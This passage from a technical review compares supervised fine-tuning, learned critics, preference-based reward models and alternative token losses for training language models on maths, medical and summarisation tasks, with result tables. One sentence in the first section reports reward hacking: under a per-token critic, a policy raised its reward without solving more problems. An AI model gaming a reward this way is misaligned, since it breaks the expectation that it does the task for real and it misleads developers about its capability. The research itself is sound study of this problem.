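The full comparison covers three datasets and three models. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that extend about two points on either side. The learned critic is the version that evaluates a solution only at its last token.

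| Dataset and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | With correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
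| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned critic led in seven of nine rows, but only its gains on GSM8K clearly exceed the statistical error. Critics that judged every token were less reliable. One reduced Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score to 38.4, far below the score from supervised fine-tuning, because the policy learned to raise its reward without solving more problems.

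Unlike the main comparison for RARO, this one gives the fine-tuned model reasoning to learn from, so room to reason alone can't explain the gains on GSM8K. The gains may come from the labels. Every question in the three datasets has one correct final answer, so if the demonstration is right, checking whether the policy agrees with it is the same as checking whether the policy is correct. The learned critic therefore receives nearly the same information as the method in the last column, and its scores on GSM8K are close to that method's.

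The reward class assumption allows the use of this information. A developer who decides that only the final answer counts makes a claim about correctness without restricting the writer's style. Supervised fine-tuning can't use this claim because it trains the model to predict every word of the solution. The experiment shows that such knowledge is valuable when it is available. It doesn't show that the critic could have found the rule itself, and the score of 31 with the simple labels suggests that it couldn't.

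People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, while language models wrote most of the reasoning in the other two datasets. The large gains on GSM8K would make sense if human writers are further outside the student's policy class than other models are. But GSM8K also suits the critic better because a wrong solution rarely reaches the right number by luck, whereas a random guess on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, matches the expert's answer one time in ten. The comparison also lacks scores for the models before fine-tuning. If they already solved most GSM8K problems, fine-tuning on short human solutions may have made them worse, and the critic may mainly have avoided that harm.

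### Whether judging is simpler than writing

The reward class assumption is useful only if correctness is simpler to learn than a policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for a related kind of training, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question. Unlike demonstrations, these preference data include examples of worse answers.

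A common model of such comparisons gives each answer a reward and assumes that

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A policy can serve as a reward function here, with $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. If a policy gives one answer a probability of 0.03 and another 0.01, it predicts that people will prefer the first answer three times in four. A developer can therefore fit a policy directly to the preferences, instead of first fitting a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under it.

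Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward function and then running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the preferences. Suppose the reward functions in the class are exactly the logarithms of the policies in the class. Fitting a reward function to the preferences then finds the same function as fitting the logarithm of a policy, so $r = \log\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers returns a policy proportional to $e^{r}$, which is $\pi$ itself. Sampling from the model also can't add any information about what people prefer.

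Using a separate reward model improved results in the experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which trained Pythia models to summarise online posts. GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. After direct training on preferences, a model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model of the same size on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the first model, and trained that model to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest. This raised its win rate to 59.3 per cent. A second round of direct training instead raised it only to 52.2 per cent. Both second stages used the same loss, settings and number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

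They propose that a good reward function for summaries is simpler than a good policy, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Under this hypothesis, training the reward model produces a fairly simple function, and reinforcement learning is limited to policies that are best for such functions. The bonus for variety leaves one best policy per reward function, so this set of policies is no larger than the set of simple reward functions.

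Several results fit this proposal. The reward model predicted people's choices on new pairs better than a policy of the same size, with an average likelihood of 0.593 compared with 0.567. When the researchers sampled up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and used a reward model to pick the best, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion. But making the policy larger clearly improved the summaries.

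They also removed the supposed gap in difficulty between writing and judging summaries. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging. Second, they kept summaries at full length but scored each by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human summary hidden from the model. A judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The table shows the 1.4B model's scores before and after the stage with a learned reward.

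| Task | Direct training | After the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Full summaries, word overlap with a hidden text | 0.354 | 0.352 |

As predicted, the benefit nearly disappeared in both cases. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying how simple correctness is. It also makes some other explanations less likely, because the model hardly improved even though it still trained on its own samples and had help from a separate reward model.

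Other causes remain possible. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. When the score depends on a hidden text, the reward model may be inaccurate, in which case training against it wouldn't help, however simple or complex the policy. The researchers also tested some rival explanations on ordinary summaries. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage raised the 1.4B model's win rate by only half a point. A learned reward still helped when they restricted the preferences to summaries from one model, but that benefit should have disappeared if it came from more varied data.

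Critics trained on demonstrations show a similar difference between judging answers and writing them. Cai and colleagues had their largest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and compare them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. Fanconi and colleagues used a critic's reward to choose among 16 solutions, which beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. Even their critic trained on medical questions improved the choice among solutions to school maths problems by 12 to 13 points.

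Some of this benefit comes from having many samples, since a majority vote among them can improve accuracy without a critic. Fanconi and colleagues found that the critic helped most when there were few samples, and that with many samples the best method was a majority vote weighted by the critic's rewards.

If judging is simpler, the central premise of Joshi and colleagues becomes more plausible. But the guarantee for reward hedging requires a small reward class, which Swamy and colleagues never specify. They rely on training to find a simple function among those the network can represent, and the same tendency could also explain why supervised fine-tuning works.

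### Changing the loss and nothing else

Researchers have often found that models generalise better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, is a frequently cited example, and Swamy and colleagues cite it for its evidence from visual reasoning. But a reinforcement learner that can check its answers has information that the demonstrations don't contain, so its success doesn't show that the demonstrations were too complicated to copy.

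Changing the fine-tuning loss avoids that problem, because the model, examples and amount of training can all stay the same. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, replace the log loss for each token with

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary log loss. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is $1 - p$.

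The choice of $\alpha$ determines how much the model learns from surprising tokens. The gradient that raises the demonstrated token's score has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, this size is 0.99 under log loss and about 0.01 under the loss $1-p$. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the two losses give almost equal gradients, at 0.10 and 0.09. Tokens to which the model assigns very low probability therefore have little effect on training under the loss $1-p$, while under log loss they produce the largest gradients.

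Minimising the loss $1-p$ can also be interpreted as reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a token drawn from the model matches the demonstrated one and 0 otherwise. Log loss is equivalent to a reward of $1/p$ for a match, which becomes very large for unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues reached essentially the same loss by starting from reinforcement learning and rescaling the gradient.

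Such a loss can protect against misspecification. In the example with one unusual answer in a thousand, the nearly perfect policy A had a higher log loss than policy B, which picks from a million strings. If each answer is a single token, the average of $1-p$ is 0.001 for A and 0.999999 for B, so minimising the new loss selects A. But the selected policy may no longer reproduce the demonstrator's frequencies. If a demonstrator answers 17 in 60 per cent of cases and 15 in the rest, the policy with the lowest loss always answers 17. This improves accuracy if the more common answer is correct, but it removes variety and can harm coverage.

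Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same solved maths problems and averaged their scores on five tests. The last column shows the results of training with log loss but skipping every token whose probability is below 0.2.

| Model | Untrained | Log loss | Loss $1-p$ | Log loss without unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
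| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

For the two Qwen models, ordinary fine-tuning added only about two points, while the alternatives added between 16 and 18. The alternatives achieved these gains without a critic, samples from the model or any reasoning beyond that in the demonstrations. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in other experiments may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly chosen loss.

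Skipping the unlikely tokens worked about as well as changing the loss on every token, so most of the harm must have come from the unlikely ones. Some of these may reflect a writer's arbitrary choices, which would support the view that the demonstrator was too complicated. Others may be mistakes in the solutions, or steps beyond the model's ability. Training on them could also have disrupted what the model had already learned.

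The other subjects help to distinguish these explanations. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in maths, 0.5 in medical questions and 0.01 in puzzles about words drawn with text characters. The two losses performed about equally in medicine, and log loss did better in the puzzles. A demonstrator's complexity wouldn't by itself produce this pattern, since the puzzles follow fixed rules and leave the writer little freedom. But the puzzles are unfamiliar to the model, so nearly every token it needs to learn from is unlikely at first, and it learns almost nothing from a loss that ignores unlikely tokens.
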